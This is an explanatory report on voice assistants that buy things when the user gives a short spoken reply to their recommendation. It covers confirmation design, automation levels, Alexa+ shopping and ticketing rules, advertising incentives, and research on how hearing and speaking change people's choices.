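# Acting on AI recommendations by voice: the missing confirmation step and how to keep a human decision

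## What step disappears when a spoken reply carries out an AI's recommendation?

A voice assistant is software that takes spoken requests and answers aloud, usually through a phone, a car or a home speaker. Early assistants mostly carried out orders that the user had worked out, such as setting a timer or playing a particular song. Newer ones can also work out an action themselves, propose it and then carry it out. A *recommendation* is an action that the system proposes with the details already filled in. A *follow-up command* is a short spoken reply, such as "do it", that makes the system carry out what it has just recommended.

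The idea predates the current generation of AI. *Four More Advanced Patterns for Applying Voice and AI*, a 2018 blog post by the consultancy CapTech, described a "concierge" that would suggest a restaurant for an anniversary, then make the reservation, add it to the calendar and perhaps order the car. The important issue for the person replying is how much of the decision they still make.

### One flight, bought two ways

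In a hypothetical case, someone who is cooking asks the kitchen speaker how best to get to a cousin's wedding. The assistant recommends a non-refundable direct flight on Friday morning for $640. The cook says, "Okay, do that," and the assistant buys the ticket with a stored card.

Here is the same purchase next to its equivalent on an ordinary travel website.

| | Travel website | Kitchen speaker |
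|---|---|---|
| Who fills in the details | The user picks the route, date and fare; the site may add a stored name and card | The assistant supplies everything, including the choice of flight |
| Who sees the total | The user, on a page that stays up until they leave it | Nobody; the user hears it once, in the middle of some advice |
| Which act commits | A click on a "Pay" button | "Okay, do that" |
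| Where the user can still stop | On every page before the click | Before the reply; afterwards only if the airline allows it |

*Commitment* is the act after which the action goes ahead unless someone stops it. Both purchases have one, but only the website has a pause between choosing a flight and buying it, when the user can see the order and nothing happens. Many people click straight through that pause, but the purchase in the kitchen doesn't have one at all.

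Web designers have long treated this kind of purchase as risky. *Error Prevention (Legal, Financial, Data)*, guidance from the web standards body W3C, gives the example of a user who buys a non-refundable airline ticket for the wrong date and can end up with a useless ticket. Under the rule in W3C's *Understanding WCAG 2.0* (2010), a page that takes money should meet at least one of three conditions: the user can reverse the submission, the page checks the user's entries and offers a chance to correct them, or the user can review, confirm and correct the information before finalising it. The rule doesn't require every shop to show a review page, and it covers web pages rather than voice purchases, but the kitchen purchase seems to meet none of the three conditions.

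Whether the cook can back out later depends on the airline. Researchers often test customer-service agents on the rules of a fictional airline. In the version that *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) reproduces, a customer can cancel any reservation within 24 hours of booking. After that, as *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) spells out, "accidental booking" is not by itself a ground for cancelling. Under these rules, a cook who notices the mistake on the third day probably can't cancel the ticket.

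### Accepting and ordering in one breath

In the reply "Okay, do that", "Okay" accepts the advice (yes, that sounds like the right flight) and "do that" orders a purchase. In ordinary talk, people often accept advice without ordering anything. *An Empirical Model of Acknowledgment for Spoken-Language Systems* gives an example in which a user hears driving directions and answers "Okay", which conveys that the user has understood and accepted them but is not an instruction to start the car. *Toward Connecting Speech Acts and Search Actions in Conversational Search Tasks* (2023) similarly sorts utterances into 12 kinds and treats accepting a partner's request as a different kind from confirming something when the agent asks.

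The word "that" also lets the user place an order without stating what it is. On the website, the user has to specify the order and can't reach the payment page without choosing a flight date. In the kitchen, the assistant's last sentence contains the whole order, and the cook only has to refer to it. The cook doesn't have to remember the price, or even to have heard it.

One could argue that no step is missing when the assistant names the flight and the price and the user says yes. Some current standards might count that as confirmation. *τ²-Bench* (2025), a test of conversational agents, includes an airline policy that requires the agent to list the details of an action and obtain an explicit "yes" before changing a booking. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test for voice agents, also covers timing. Where the agent's instructions call for confirmation, the agent must pause for it after looking things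 up and before doing anything costly or irreversible, and a summary afterwards doesn't count. It also penalises irreversible actions taken without a clear signal that the user wants that specific action.

The kitchen exchange arguably satisfies both rules. The assistant gave the details, the user spoke before the purchase, and "do that" is a fairly clear signal. But neither rule covers how the user understood the details. Someone who has asked for advice hears "$640, non-refundable" as part of the recommendation, but would hear the same words as the terms of a contract if the assistant had first said "I am about to buy this."

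### Two kinds of error, two kinds of confirmation

A *transmission error* happens when the system acts on something other than what the user said or meant. For example, the assistant may have mentioned two flights and taken "that" to mean the wrong one, or the cook may have only wanted the flight added to the calendar. A *judgement error* happens when the system understood correctly but the recommended action is wrong, or is not what the user would want on reflection. For example, the recommended flight may land on Friday at noon when the family dinner is on Thursday.

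Confirmation in spoken systems developed largely as a defence against transmission errors. *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (2011) describes NJFun, a spoken information system that learned by trial when to confirm its speech recogniser's output and when to carry on without checking. The designers wanted these checks to catch misrecognised speech, not to assess whether a user should visit a winery, for example.

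With *explicit confirmation*, the system states the action and waits for a separate yes before acting. With *implicit confirmation*, the system states what it understood while going ahead, and the user has to object if something is wrong. A travel system in *Metrics for Evaluating Dialogue Strategies in a Spoken Language System* uses implicit confirmation when it asks for the departure time in a question that also confirms the two cities. If it has a city wrong, the user corrects it and loses only a few seconds, because the system has only moved on to its next question. A system that says "Booking the Friday flight for $640 now" is also using implicit confirmation, but it is spending the money as it goes ahead.

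Neither kind helps much with the Thursday dinner, unless hearing the details again makes the cook reconsider. A judgement error may show only in the tone of the reply. *Hear2Act* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) contains 480 scenarios built around simulated users with unstated needs. In one, the user asks for a cheap flight but doesn't mention that they would also prefer to travel by day. When the assistant recommends a flight that fails only on that preference, the user says "That could work..." in a hesitant voice.

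Human listeners could hear the doubt, correctly telling satisfied from unsatisfied replies in 92% of the clips. But when two audio-capable models were given the sound as well as the transcript, the share of dialogues that ended on the best option rose only from 14.3% to 15.1%. It rose to 39.6% when the models first wrote down whether the user seemed satisfied and then worked from that note. Both models were small and the voices were synthetic, so the audio result may not carry over to the best assistants on sale. The problem looks much the same in the text part of the experiment, which used larger and more recent models. In 69.7% of dialogues, five of these models, working from the transcript alone, stopped on a worse option than they could have found. That share fell to 26.7% when Liu and colleagues told them whether the user was satisfied.

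### What counts as a decision point

A *decision point* is a moment before commitment when a person knows what will happen, can refuse, and has time to consider. The act that commits them should also be unlikely to happen by accident.

The cook can refuse the ticket by saying no or by not answering. The cook is less sure of the details, though, having heard the price only once, while cooking, with no way to glance back at it. Nothing forces a quick answer, and in principle a spoken offer could stay open all evening, but a pause in conversation invites a reply more than an open browser tab does.

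Speech differs from a button most in the risk of accidental approval. People often say "okay, do that" to each other, and the system has to work out whom they are addressing. *Duplex-MPE* (2026) tested eight speech systems in conversations among several people and an assistant named Aria. Naming Aria changed the speech systems' response rates by at most 1.2 percentage points in either direction, whereas a model that read a transcript with the speakers labelled responded to 94.7% of requests that named Aria and 30.4% of matching requests that didn't. One of the speech systems, MiniCPM-o, spoke after 186 of 4,704 requests meant for other people or devices, or 4.0%. That would be a terrible rate for pressing "Pay" by mistake, but it measures speaking out of turn, not making purchases, and an accidental purchase would also require a recommendation still waiting for an answer.

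### Approval, veto and standing instructions

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles, introduced a ten-level scale of automation that people still use. The middle levels are the relevant ones for the kitchen. As the aviation safety site SKYbrary describes them, the computer at level 4 recommends one way to do the task. At level 5 it "executes that recommendation when and if the human approves". At level 6 it executes by itself unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time, and at level 7 it chooses, acts and informs the human.

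*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) restated the scale and divided the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. The kitchen speaker handles all four, and the person contributes only a spoken reply between the third and the fourth.

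A website that highlights a "best flight" and leaves the buying to the user is at level 4. The kitchen speaker is at level 5. If the cook leaves the room without answering, a level 5 system doesn't buy the ticket, but a level 6 system buys it once the time allowed for cancelling (the *veto window*) runs out. Placing the speaker at level 5 assumes that the cook meant "okay, do that" as approval. If the cook only meant that the flight sounded good, the system has in effect acted at level 7, and a log of the conversation would look the same.

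Current agent software uses simpler versions of the same scale. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), which describes AI agents for scientific computing, has three settings. At "assist" the agent only answers and proposes, at "approve" it acts but must ask before riskier steps, and at "autopilot" it acts without confirmation. Under "approve", the default, the agent always asks before submitting a workflow, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. *Magentic-UI* (2025) makes the level depend on the action. Developers mark each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The system asks the user about "always" actions, and a language model judges whether "maybe" actions need approval. Speech can also replace the button. Webex's *Understand and manage AI-suggested actions*, early-access documentation for customer-service software, gives updating a customer's contact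 details after "verbal confirmation" as an example of an action that needs no approval from staff.

Standing instructions, which CapTech called "agentive" and described as "When X happens, do Y", are different. If the cook had said on Monday, "Buy the Friday flight if it drops below $500," the assistant would not ask for a reply when the fare fell. The cook would have composed the order, including the price limit, and done any deliberating on Monday. Advance authorisation has its own difficulties, mostly in deciding where to set the limits. A follow-up command is nearly the reverse, because the system composes the order and the user is present when it is carried out.

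### Why psychologists treat commitment as a moment of its own

All of this assumes that the moment before commitment matters because people think differently then. The classic evidence comes from Heckhausen and Gollwitzer's *Thought Contents and Cognitive Functioning in Motivational versus Volitional States of Mind* (1987). They told 82 female students that they would write a creative story from a set of pictures, either colour or black-and-white. Half could choose the set, and the other half expected the experimenter to assign one. The experimenter interrupted some students before the choice or assignment and others shortly after, and asked what they had been thinking.

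Students about to choose reported an average of 3.34 deliberative thoughts (which set appeals more, which will go better, how to decide). Those who had just chosen reported 0.79. Students waiting to be assigned a set reported only 1.11, though they had seen the same sample pictures. In a second experiment with 64 students, memory span for lists of words rose from 5.13 to 5.63 among those about to choose and did not rise in any other group. Heckhausen and Gollwitzer took this as a sign that people are more open to new information before they decide. They compared the decision to Caesar crossing the Rubicon, and their model is still named after the crossing. *Motivation and Volition in the Course of Action* (Achtziger and Gollwitzer, 2018) still presents the clear boundary between deliberating and acting as the model's major innovation.

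Although the assistant has already made a choice, the cook can refuse it, unlike the students who waited for an assignment and had no say. The experimenter also encouraged deliberation by warning against impulsive choices, telling the choosing students to take their time, and giving everyone discouraging feedback on an earlier choice to make snap judgements less likely. A quick spoken "okay" is the sort of decision these measures were meant to prevent. The samples were small, the first experiment relied on people's reports of their own thoughts, and Heckhausen and Gollwitzer cautioned against exaggerating the contrast between the two states of mind. Nobody in either experiment accepted a recommendation or ordered anything by voice.

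The theory gives a reason to care about the gap before commitment, but it doesn't show that a voice interface removes that gap or that an extra prompt would restore it. If the theory does apply in the kitchen, designers who add "Shall I go ahead?" after "do that" may be asking too late, when the person has already stopped weighing the flight.

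## Which consumer assistants let people act on a recommendation by voice?

Amazon sells an assistant that comes close to the hypothetical example of the cook's flight. Alexa+, the AI-based successor to the Alexa voice assistant, can suggest a concert, a restaurant or a pizza and then place the order in the same conversation. At the launch event in February 2025, Amazon demonstrated that a user could finalise a plan by saying "Alexa, book it", according to Engadget's *Amazon Alexa+ event liveblog*. The steps between that command and the payment depend on what the user is buying and who is selling it.

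### Ordering and booking with Alexa+

Alexa users can order goods from Amazon's own store by voice. According to Amazon's *Place Orders with Alexa*, the user says "Order" and the name of an item, Alexa adds a selection to the cart, and the user then follows "the prompts". Amazon doesn't explain what the prompts are, but they may well include a separate request for confirmation. Amazon's *Shopping with Alexa+* lists "Buy [item] now" and "Place my order" among the things a user can say, but doesn't describe what happens next. To cancel, the user says "Cancel my order".

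Alexa charges the account's default payment method and ships to its default address, according to Amazon's *What Do I Need to Place Orders with Alexa?*. Amazon's *Buy Now Ordering* explains that when someone places a first order by card, Amazon stores the card as the default for one-click purchases and enables it for Alexa too. Many customers will therefore have set up their default payment method without thinking about Alexa.

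The protections are mostly optional. A user can require a four-digit code (Amazon's *Require a Voice Code for Purchases with Alexa*) or switch voice purchasing off altogether (Amazon's *Turn Alexa Voice Purchasing On or Off*). A user can also restrict orders to voices that Alexa recognises, but this restriction doesn't cover Amazon Pay transactions or digital purchases such as Kindle books (Amazon's *Manage an Alexa Voice ID for Purchases with Alexa*). An older Android Central guide, *How to prevent kids from making purchases on your Amazon Echo devices*, describes a setting in which Alexa asks for the code only when it doesn't recognise the speaker. Amazon's instructions for these settings don't give the default for voice purchasing, but an undated iDownloadBlog guide reports that it is on.

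A code makes accidental approval much less likely, since people rarely say four particular digits in passing, but it doesn't improve the choice of product. Another Alexa+ default makes accidental approval more likely. According to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*, joining Alexa+ turns on Follow Up Mode, which keeps the microphone open briefly after an answer so that the user can reply without saying "Alexa" again.

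Buying tickets involves more conversation. Amazon's *About Ticketing with Alexa+* explains that Alexa asks follow-up questions to confirm the date, venue and seating preferences, and a device with a screen also displays them. The booking goes through after the user confirms the details. Users have to contact the ticket seller for a cancellation or refund.

In *I tasked Alexa Plus with tackling my to-do list*, Jennifer Pattison Tuohy, a reviewer for The Verge, describes trying to buy concert tickets by voice in the summer of 2025. She asked Alexa what events it could buy tickets for, saw a Chris Isaak concert in the list on her screen and told Alexa to book it. Alexa found balcony seats at $98.15 each, showed her more expensive ones and asked how many she wanted. It then took her through each step to a page much like a travel website's, with a checkout button and her card details already filled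 in. She backed out there, and Alexa confirmed that it had released the tickets. Later that day, she got a message in the Alexa app saying that anyone with access to her devices could order tickets, and she wrote that she would like a PIN.

Her restaurant booking went worse, even though Alexa asked first. It asked whether to book a table on "Friday, July 31st", and she said yes. July 31st was a Thursday, and Alexa booked the Thursday. She found out from the restaurant service's text message and had Alexa move the booking. Explicit confirmation failed here because the question itself contained the mistake, and a date that sounds right is hard to check by ear. In Consumer Reports' *Alexa+ Is the Upgrade Amazon’s Assistant Desperately Needed*, the reviewer booked a restaurant without trouble, but when he tried to order an Uber, Alexa+ got both his home address and his destination wrong. These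 are two people's experiences with an early version, so they don't give an error rate.

Food delivery relies most on the screen. In its announcement of ordering from Grubhub and Uber Eats, Amazon promises a summary of every item, quantity and price, with the total, before the purchase. Amazon's *About Food Ordering with Alexa+* also describes a checkout screen showing the delivery address and payment method. Alexa can't cancel an order once it is placed, so the user has to contact the delivery service to cancel. Amazon's *How to Book Rides with Alexa+* includes a step where the user confirms or edits the booking, and *How to Request Home Services with Alexa+* includes the same step before Alexa sends a request to a cleaner or repair service.

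### What Amazon requires of other companies

Outside companies can connect their services to Alexa+ through add-ons, and Amazon's rules for these are much more specific than its advice to customers. Its *Functional Requirements*, last updated in July 2026, requires developers to obtain explicit confirmation, with the key details, before any payment, cancellation or deletion. The customer must get the full price breakdown first. On a device without a screen, the add-on must read back all the key details and wait for an explicit "yes" before any commitment.

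Amazon's *Policy Requirements* sets extra conditions for some kinds of purchase. A shopping add-on that sells something for more than $100 needs a spoken confirmation, a four-digit voice code and a written confirmation, and must explain the refund policy before the purchase. Booking add-ons must confirm the details aloud before going ahead, then confirm the booking aloud and in writing, and let the customer cancel in a later conversation. Amazon also rejects any financial add-on that presents a specific financial course of action as the preferred one.

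Amazon controls the payment stage in Alexa+. It tells developers in its checkout guide that Alexa+ handles the voice PIN, the choice of card and the purchase confirmation. When a customer says "Buy this" or "Book this hotel", Alexa+ uses the earlier conversation to identify what "this" refers to and starts the checkout.

If an airline's add-on sold the cook's flight through a speaker without a screen, "Okay, do that" should therefore only start the checkout. Alexa would still have to read back the flight and the price and wait for a yes. On paper, that is a real improvement on the kitchen purchase. But these are conditions for passing Amazon's certification, and they don't show how often live add-ons comply. Amazon also recommends keeping spoken responses under 30 seconds, which leaves little time for an itinerary and a full price breakdown.

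### From an advertisement to a ticket

On June 23, 2026, Amazon introduced Alexa+ Agentic Ads, which let someone who sees an ad on an Echo Show, Amazon's speaker with a screen, buy the product by talking to Alexa. Amazon's *Order a pizza or buy concert tickets* (2026) calls this the first format to take a customer from ad to purchase without leaving the conversation. The first partners included the pizza chain Papa Johns and the musicians Beck, Jill Scott and Omar Courtz.

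At the Cannes Lions advertising festival, Amazon demonstrated a woman using Alexa to look for tickets to see Jill Scott. According to Marketing Dive, which saw the demonstration, she told Alexa that the concert was for her mother's birthday, then that she was willing to pay more for premium seats. Alexa narrowed the results each time, and she found front-row seats on Ticketmaster using only her voice. Marketing Dive's summary ends before the payment. According to Amazon's announcement, which describes the process in general terms, customers can check availability, get prices and book their chosen seats, and the tickets arrive in their Ticketmaster account.

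Neither account includes the most important exchange, between "those seats" and the charge. Alexa may have repeated the total and asked the user to confirm it, as the help page on ticketing suggests. Amazon's announcement doesn't mention a confirmation step, a voice code or a way to cancel.

The woman in the demonstration decides much more than the cook did. She provides the occasion and the budget, and she keeps searching until she finds seats she likes. Amazon's pizza example is closer to the cook's situation. Someone asks Alexa for dinner ideas on a Friday night, sees a Papa Johns ad and starts an order. Alexa remembers their favourite toppings and asks if they want a large pepperoni, which they can answer in one word.

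Charlotte Maines, the Amazon vice president in charge of the format, told Marketing Dive that customers don't have to use rigid phrases for the ads to complete an action, because the ads can also respond to subtler cues. That makes conversation easier, but it is hard to reconcile with the explicit confirmation Amazon requires of add-ons. A customer who says "ooh, front row" has given a cue, though she may still be asked to confirm. Amazon hasn't said whether the add-on rules also apply to the ads.

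### Shopping in the Amazon app

Alexa for Shopping, which Amazon announced on May 13, 2026, merges Alexa+ with Rufus, the assistant in Amazon's shopping app. Digital Commerce 360 reported that customers can use it by voice, touch or both, and that it is free to anyone signed in to an Amazon account. It recommends and compares products, fills a cart and tracks prices.

Most ways to buy through Amazon's assistant still end on a screen. According to a description Amazon updated in late October 2026, customers can ask for things such as "my favorite protein bars" and then "check out with a tap". Scheduled tasks can add pet food to the cart every month, but the customer reviews the cart and pays. For some products from other shops, the customer taps a "Buy For Me" button, and Amazon completes the purchase with the customer's saved payment and shipping details. The exception is that customers can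 tell the assistant to buy something when it reaches a target price, and it can do so later with the default payment method. Amazon's description doesn't cover voice codes or how to cancel any of these purchases.

### Google, OpenAI and Apple

Google has a purchasing agent in its search engine and in AI Mode, its conversational version of search. The agent watches the price of a product and, when the price falls, can buy it on the shop's website using Google Pay. The retailers Google names are Wayfair, Chewy, Quince and some Shopify shops. Search Engine Journal quotes Google as saying it will "only buy after you've confirmed the purchase and shipping details", so the user explicitly confirms a purchase they asked for earlier, possibly days earlier. The article doesn't cover Gemini, Google's voice and chat assistant, so it is unclear from the article whether a user can give that confirmation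 aloud.

OpenAI has retired Instant Checkout, a purchasing feature. Search Engine Journal reports that it had reached roughly thirty Shopify merchants after six months. Its retirement removes one way to go from a recommendation to payment, but doesn't establish what ChatGPT's voice mode can do through other connected services.

Apple was late to this kind of assistant. In *Alexa+ is a buggy embarrassment*, the technology writer David Pogue (posting as pogueman) expected an AI version of Siri to reach iPhones in the autumn of 2026, but he didn't describe how it would handle purchases. The table leaves out Siri and ChatGPT's voice mode because this report hasn't established their confirmation rules. "Not stated" in the table means that the accounts above don't settle the point, so the step may still exist.

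| Product | Before payment | Separate yes | Code or speaker check | Cancelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's store, through Alexa | "Prompts", with no details given | Not stated | Both available; the user has to turn on the code | "Cancel my order" |
| Tickets, through Alexa+ | Questions about date, venue and seats; details on any screen | Yes, the user confirms the details | Not stated; Tuohy wanted a PIN in 2025 | Through the ticket seller |
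| Food delivery, through Alexa+ | Items, total, address and payment method on screen | The user checks out, then sees a summary | Not stated | Through the delivery service |
| Other companies' add-ons | Full price breakdown; a read-back if there is no screen | Required | Code required for shopping over $100 | Required for shopping and bookings |
| Agentic Ads | Prices and seats, if the customer asks | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
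| Alexa for Shopping | A cart to review | A tap, except for purchases at a target price | Not stated | Not stated |
| Google's purchasing agent | Purchase and shipping details | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |

Current products thus commonly require a separate confirmation, and none of these documents shows an assistant that routinely charges people as soon as they accept its advice. But the documents seldom show whether the confirmation step gives people enough information, and enough of a pause, to count as a decision point.

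### A decade of voice shopping

People could accept recommendations by voice before Alexa+. When someone asked the original Alexa for a product they hadn't bought before, it suggested one that Amazon had labeled "Amazon's Choice", and they could order it by saying yes. Users could add a four-digit code that Alexa would ask for to make sure the order was intentional (Fortune, 2017). All voice purchases used Amazon's 1-Click payment method.

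People worried early on about accidental orders. iDownloadBlog warned about users who forgot that Alexa was listening and about other people in the house ordering things they shouldn't, and Android Central wrote its guide for parents. Amazon's older rules for outside developers, *Requirements for Skills that Allow Purchases*, also addressed this problem by requiring their software to ask for a customer's voice code, if the customer had turned one on, before completing a transaction.

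Voice shopping never grew as forecasters expected. In March 2018, OC&C Strategy Consultants predicted that it would rise from $2 billion to more than $40 billion in the US and UK by 2022. Search Engine Journal says the forecast was off by an order of magnitude, but gives no measured total for 2022. Its general verdict fits with PYMNTS's *Block’s Dessa Fixes the Conversation, Not the Checkout* (2026), which reports that voice commerce has faced the same obstacles for ten years, including turning speech into accurate orders and verifying who is speaking. Square, which makes payment equipment, now sells a $1,999 kiosk that takes spoken restaurant orders, but customers still pay by conventional means.

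Search Engine Journal argues that voice shopping only replaced typing with speech, because the shopper still decided and confirmed, whereas buying agents take over the decision. This argument is convincing for someone reordering batteries, but less so for a purchase like the cook's, where the assistant picks the product even though the shopper is present.

### Why companies want a shorter path

Amazon appeals to customers mostly on convenience. Its food-ordering announcement promises "minimal back-and-forth", and Tuohy, a working mother of two, liked being able to arrange things while cooking or folding laundry. Android Authority thought ordering food through Alexa would probably take longer than using the delivery app, but saw a benefit for people whose hands are full or who have difficulty using a touchscreen. An additional step on a phone could remove that benefit.

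Amazon's *Payments for Alexa+* recommends that businesses let customers pay with cards they have already saved because this reduces "friction and drop-offs", meaning customers who start a purchase and don't finish it. A seller's drop-off statistics include both customers who gave up on a form and customers who saw the total and changed their minds. Under Amazon's *Alexa+ Add-on Certification Guidelines*, customers should never have to go to a website or app to finish a task, and they should always know what they are committing to.

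Advertisers also have an interest in faster purchases. Maines said that Agentic Ads "close the gap between intent and action" and called them a great opportunity for advertisers to drive "immediate purchase". eMarketer's *Amazon’s Alexa+ Agentic Ads turns AI conversations into completed purchases* describes the format as combining the ad, the landing page and the checkout in a single interaction. When those steps were separate, customers had a chance to leave between them.

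Amazon runs the Alexa assistant, sells goods in its own store and charges other companies to appear in Alexa's answers. Amazon's *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026) describes a customer who says "show me mirrorless cameras", sees a sponsored camera among the results and can say "add it to my cart". Amazon tells advertisers there that Alexa "can complete the transaction", unlike ads that end with a click to a website. Gerut (2025) reported in *Amazon’s new Alexa aims to detangle household chaos* that Panos Panay, who runs Amazon's devices business, expects Alexa+ to make money largely through shopping. Panay also suggested that Alexa could eventually order a household's regular groceries ahead of time.

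None of this shows that Alexa recommends worse products to earn more money. A sponsored camera may be a good one, and a company that wants repeat customers has reason to avoid orders they will regret. But the company that profits when customers agree quickly also decides how many questions Alexa asks before they order, and a customer who hears only one suggestion has few ways to notice that someone paid for it.

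Amazon has dealt with a smaller version of this problem. *Design the Product Recommendation*, part of its older rules for outside developers, told developers who earned a commission to disclose it as close as possible to when Alexa prompted the customer to act. Under that rule, the kitchen assistant would mention its commission on the $640 flight just before asking whether to book it.

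## Do people choose differently when they accept by voice and no further step follows?

The kitchen purchase differs from the website purchase in three ways. The cook hears the recommendation instead of reading it, speaks the answer instead of pressing a button, and has no later page on which to back out. Any of these differences could change what people buy, and an experiment that changes all three together can't show which one caused the change. Researchers have isolated the effect of hearing quite well, the effect of speaking less well, and the effect of the missing step only indirectly.

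People seem to choose differently when they listen and speak. In the experiments, they catch fewer mistakes, follow recommendations more often and remember prices less well. It is much less clear that they end up with things they don't want.

### Hearing a problem instead of reading it

Geipel and Keysar (2022), in *Listening Speaks to Our Intuition While Reading Promotes Analytic Thought*, ran five experiments with 1,243 people, using problems that have a tempting wrong answer. In one problem, a runner overtakes the person in second place, and participants have to say what place the runner is in now. Many people think of first place, but the answer is second. Participants either read the problems or heard a recording. Everyone typed or clicked their answers, so the experiments did not test the effect of speaking them.

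The table below covers four of the experiments. The effect size, d, is the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. Psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

| Task | People compared | Correct after hearing | Correct after reading | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting trivia questions with a false premise | 89 | 43% | 53% | 0.32 |
| Riddles | 353 | 25% | 35% | 0.40 |
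| Riddles, second experiment | 263 | 37% | 54% | 0.73 |
| Judging whether an argument is logically valid | 149 | 54% | 60% | 0.34 |

The remaining experiment, run in Chinese in Beijing, compared problems that contained a trap with problems that didn't. Listeners scored 26 percentage points lower on the problems with a trap, while readers scored only 15 points lower.

Listeners did about as well as readers on the trap-free questions in the first riddle experiment, getting 87% right compared with 88%. By analogy, the cook would probably take in "Friday, direct, $640" without trouble. The cook is more likely to miss a detail that sounds fine but isn't, such as a Friday arrival for a wedding with a Thursday dinner.

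One possible explanation for the gap is that listeners can't go back over what they heard. To test this, Geipel and Keysar added a group that read the riddles one phrase at a time and couldn't look back. That group solved 47%, more than the listeners but less than the people who could see a whole riddle at once. So losing the chance to look back seems to explain seven or eight points of the gap, and something else about listening seems to explain the other ten.

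Geipel and Keysar suggest that the rest comes from habit. People learn to read later and with more effort than they learn to listen, and they use writing in more formal settings, so text may put them in a more careful frame of mind. The trivia experiment offers some support. Everyone did both versions, but only those who listened first did worse when listening. Those who read first showed no difference, as if the carefulness had carried over, so the effect may be fairly easy to remove.

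The logic experiment is the weakest of the five. Participants could only answer "valid" or "invalid", so guessing would have scored 50% on average, and in a second statistical test the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = .051). More generally, these problems have one right answer, and participants receive no recommendation and have nothing at stake.

Another set of experiments is a little closer to a purchase. In *Language Modality Influences Risk Perception* (Geipel, Hadjichristidis and colleagues, 2023), 984 people read or listened to descriptions of the advantages and disadvantages of new technologies, such as vaccine strips and a bottle made of nanoplastic, then rated their risk and benefit from 1 to 9. In the third experiment, listeners rated the risk 5.79 and the benefit 7.07 on average, while readers rated them 6.37 and 6.67. Listeners also liked the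 technologies more, which statistically accounted for part of the difference.

These shifts were about half a point and appeared only for unfamiliar technologies. For nuclear energy, pesticides and genetically modified food, listeners and readers rated the risk almost the same, at 7.28 and 7.31. Geipel and colleagues think this is because people already have settled feelings about familiar things. If so, hearing about a flight instead of reading about it may not make it seem safer, but hearing about a new kind of travel insurance might. However, the participants only rated the technologies and did not decide whether to buy them.

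### Why options are harder to compare by ear

Suppose the assistant reads out three flights, each with a fare, a departure time and a refund rule. A user reading these nine facts on a screen can look back from the third fare to the first, but a listener has to remember the first fare while taking in everything that follows. It is easier to accept whichever flight the assistant recommends.

In fifteen experiments on voice shopping, reported in *Not-so Easy Listening*, Munz and Morwitz found that people who heard the options were less able to tell them apart than people who saw them, and chose the recommended item more often. They attribute the problem to the difficulty of comparing options and connect it with the load on working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once.

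Listeners also put off choosing more often. Some evidently dealt with the difficulty by not buying yet, which suggests that voice doesn't simply hurry people into buying. A kitchen assistant that offers only one flight may prevent that hesitation, because the cook has nothing to compare.

In *When voice guides our choice*, Munz adds that speech makes it harder to use information that is important but not easy to evaluate. "Direct" is easy to evaluate, because people know they would rather not change planes. "Non-refundable" takes more work, because the cook has to consider how likely the plan is to change, what a refundable ticket would cost and whether the difference is worth paying.

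In *Recommendation Modality Affects Choice*, Mariadassou, Bechler and Levav (2019) asked 724 people to choose among three options in various product categories, with one option recommended. People followed spoken recommendations more often than handwritten ones, even though they found the spoken recommender less human. The regression coefficient was 1.103. If it comes from a logistic regression, the usual method for choices like these, the odds of following the advice were about three times as high when it was spoken. Handwriting is an odd comparison for online shopping, though, and the effect may not be as large when speech is compared with an ordinary webpage.

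Jonathan Levav, one of the three researchers, told Stanford's business school that people in this kind of research hear something and can act on it while it is still salient. Later the information is less salient and so has less influence. According to the school's article, it is unclear whether people would choose the same way if they had more time. If a spoken recommendation loses influence within a few minutes, even a short wait before commitment could change some decisions, but these experiments didn't include such a wait.

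### Saying the answer instead of pressing it

In *The Effect of Preference Expression Modality on Self-Control*, Anne-Kathrin Klesse, Jonathan Levav and Caroline Goukens studied whether saying a choice aloud changes what people choose. In six laboratory and field studies, people chose between a tempting option and a more sensible one by speaking, pressing a button, writing or taking the item. Those who spoke chose the tempting option more often. Tilburg University (2016) gives the example of a restaurant where someone ordering aloud is likely to pick the chocolate mousse, while someone pressing a button is more likely to pick the fruit salad. In *How decision expression alters decisions*, Adams gives the example of a person at a vending machine who picks a Twix when speaking but a fruit snack when choosing by hand.

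Klesse, Levav and Goukens based their prediction on earlier brain research showing that speaking and moving a hand involve different parts of the anterior cingulate cortex. They reasoned that speaking might therefore give emotion more influence over the choice. The effect disappeared when people spoke a foreign language. That fits the theory if speaking a foreign language is less emotional, but people may simply think more carefully when they have to search for words.

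A different team, Schindler, Maiberger and colleagues (2023), found much the same thing with chatbots and other conversational software in *How speaking versus writing to conversational agents shapes consumers’ choice*. In one study, students read a cinema brochure about an action film and a documentary, then either recorded a voice message about the two films or typed one, by random assignment. They then picked the film they would rather see, knowing they might win tickets for it. Among the 107 students in the final sample, 66% of those who spoke chose the action film, compared with 37% of those who typed.

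In one study of hotel bookings, 56.3% of the students who spoke chose the hotel with features such as a beautiful view, compared with 30.5% of those who wrote. The students decided for themselves whether to speak or write, so the two groups may have differed from the start. In another study, 152 students ordered snacks through a digital assistant. Those who wrote were less likely to order indulgent snacks, such as deep-fried rice balls, and ordered smaller quantities. Klesse, Levav and Goukens reached a similar result on a closely related question, but with a different procedure. Their work still doesn't seem to have been directly replicated.

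The film study also differs from the kitchen in that the students talked about both films before choosing. Software that scores language for analytic thinking from 1 to 100 gave the voice messages an average of 31 and the typed ones 57. In *Expression Modalities*, Berger, Rocklage and Packard found a similar pattern in six studies of how people share opinions. People had more time to deliberate when they wrote, and the opinions they expressed were less emotional.

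The cook says only "okay, do that." If speaking affects choices because people talk themselves into a feeling, such a short reply should have little effect. If the effect comes from using the mouth instead of the hand, a short reply should be enough. The studies of snacks and desserts suggest that a short reply can matter, but the speakers in those studies had to name the item, which the cook doesn't do.

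### What a spoken "okay" can mean

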